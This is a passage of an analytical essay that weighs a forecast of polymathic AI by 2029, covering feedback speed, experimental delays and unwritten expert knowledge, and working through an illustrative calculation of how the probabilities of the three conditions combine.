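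The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, objects that proving theorems is only part of mathematics, and that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new areas. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new theory is worth more to them than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mainly want methods that work, and a machine could find many of those by trying many combinations of known ideas. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because most of its ingredients already existed.

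This is a good argument that AI research will speed up, but reaching a polymathic AI takes two steps. Success in mathematics must first carry over to AI research, and better AI research must then produce mastery of everything else. The first step is plausible because both fields give quick feedback. A researcher can test a new training method by checking how well the resulting model predicts text that was not in its training data.

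For the second step, researchers need measures of general ability that a model can't improve by learning tricks. In a reply to Patel's essay, Cindy Wu argues that defining such measures is most of the work of making AGI. Patel suggests several, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether one trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These are sensible tests of learning and reasoning, but they wouldn't show whether a model's interpretation of a painting was any good.

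In an interview with Patel, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed the selection bias in reported AI discoveries, since people announce the problems a model solves and seldom the ones it fails to solve. Tao also thinks AI has made papers richer and broader but not deeper, and he expects teams of people and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer. If he is right, AI could be extremely valuable to mathematicians for years without outperforming the best of them on its own.

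### Fields without quick feedback

Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, attributes AI's success in programming, mathematics and weather forecasting to plentiful data and quick, clear feedback, which AlphaZero also had. AI succeeds in such fields first, so its recent progress may be a poor guide to progress in other fields. Even in mathematics, feedback can be slow when the result is a new concept rather than a proof. In Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, they discuss conceptual breakthroughs whose value may take a century to establish.

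People have overestimated this kind of obstacle before. In a conversation published by McDowell (2026), Demis Hassabis recalls that most people expected AI to need another 10 or 20 years of data and better algorithms to solve protein structure prediction. Slow feedback also limits human experts. A historian who never learns whether a theory is right can't improve by trial and error as a chess player can, so H(f) may be fairly low in such fields. But a low H(f) doesn't make it easier to prove that a machine has passed it, because the judges are other historians.

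Experiments create a different kind of delay. Mukunda notes that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, and that it isn't clear superintelligence would change that. A trial of a cancer treatment can take years, even if a machine came up with the treatment quickly.

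Amodei nevertheless thinks AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, presumably in part by choosing better experiments and running many at once. For Mundie's forecast, the delay matters more to the cross-domain condition than to the depth condition. A machine can be a better biologist than anyone alive without curing cancer by 2029, since human biologists have to wait for the same experiments. But if it proposed an important link between diet and a disease in 2028, doctors might not know whether the link was true until well after the deadline, whereas discoveries that connect mathematics with computer science don't involve that wait.

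The third obstacle is that much expert knowledge is never written down. Mukunda gives the first aeroplanes as an example. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the government and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but he designed a plane that was meant to be stable by itself, and it fell into the Potomac. The Wrights, who were bicycle mechanics, knew from practice that a rider keeps an unstable machine upright with constant small corrections, and they combined this knowledge with wind-tunnel tests of up to 200 wing shapes. Controlling a plane the same way seemed natural to them because they had built and ridden bicycles, not just read about them.

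A model trained on text learns such things only to the extent that someone has described them. The same may be true of a chemist's sense that a reaction is going wrong, or a conservator's judgement of a damaged painting. Patel, who has argued for more than a year that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job, says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything outside well-defined tasks.

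Kokotajlo expects this weakness to disappear fairly soon after AI automates its own development, because faster research would produce models that learn efficiently from experience. Even Erdil thinks that by the end of 2027 AI will control robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Models could also learn from their users, since millions of professionals now correct their mistakes every day. But a machine still needs time in laboratories and museums to gain this experience, and a fast learner that appeared in 2028 would have little more than a year before the deadline.

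### Multiplying the chances

Mundie's forecast requires several things to happen together, and people tend to overestimate the chance of such combinations. Suppose the chance of depth in the main sciences by October 2029 is 0.8. If that happens, the chance of breadth across the whole list is 0.7, and if both happen, the chance of cross-domain discovery is 0.6. These figures are only illustrations. The chance of all three is

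P(D) × P(B given D) × P(C given D and B) = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34.

Suppose that in 80 of 100 possible futures a machine has depth in the sciences, that 56 of those 80 also have breadth, and that about 34 of those 56 also have cross-domain discoveries. Each step is more likely than not given the one before it, but the forecast still fails in about two thirds of the futures.

The second and third figures must be conditional because the three outcomes share causes. If better training methods or automated research gave a machine depth in physics and chemistry, the same methods would probably help it in other fields. Breadth also includes depth in the main sciences by definition, so the overall chance of breadth is 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If cross-domain discoveries occur in 60% of the futures with breadth and in 20% of the others, their overall chance is about 0.42. Multiplying the three overall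 chances gives 0.8 × 0.56 × 0.42, or about 0.19, which is far too low because it counts the same difficulties more than once.

Critics can misuse this kind of calculation to make almost any forecast look doubtful by dividing it into more steps. Ten steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. The problem is worse if the probability given for each step ignores what success in the earlier steps would imply.

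The answer is also sensitive to the three figures. Raising each by 0.1 gives about 0.50, and lowering each by 0.1 gives 0.21. Doubts about the humanities mainly affect the middle figure, and lowering it from 0.7 to 0.3 reduces the answer to about 0.14.
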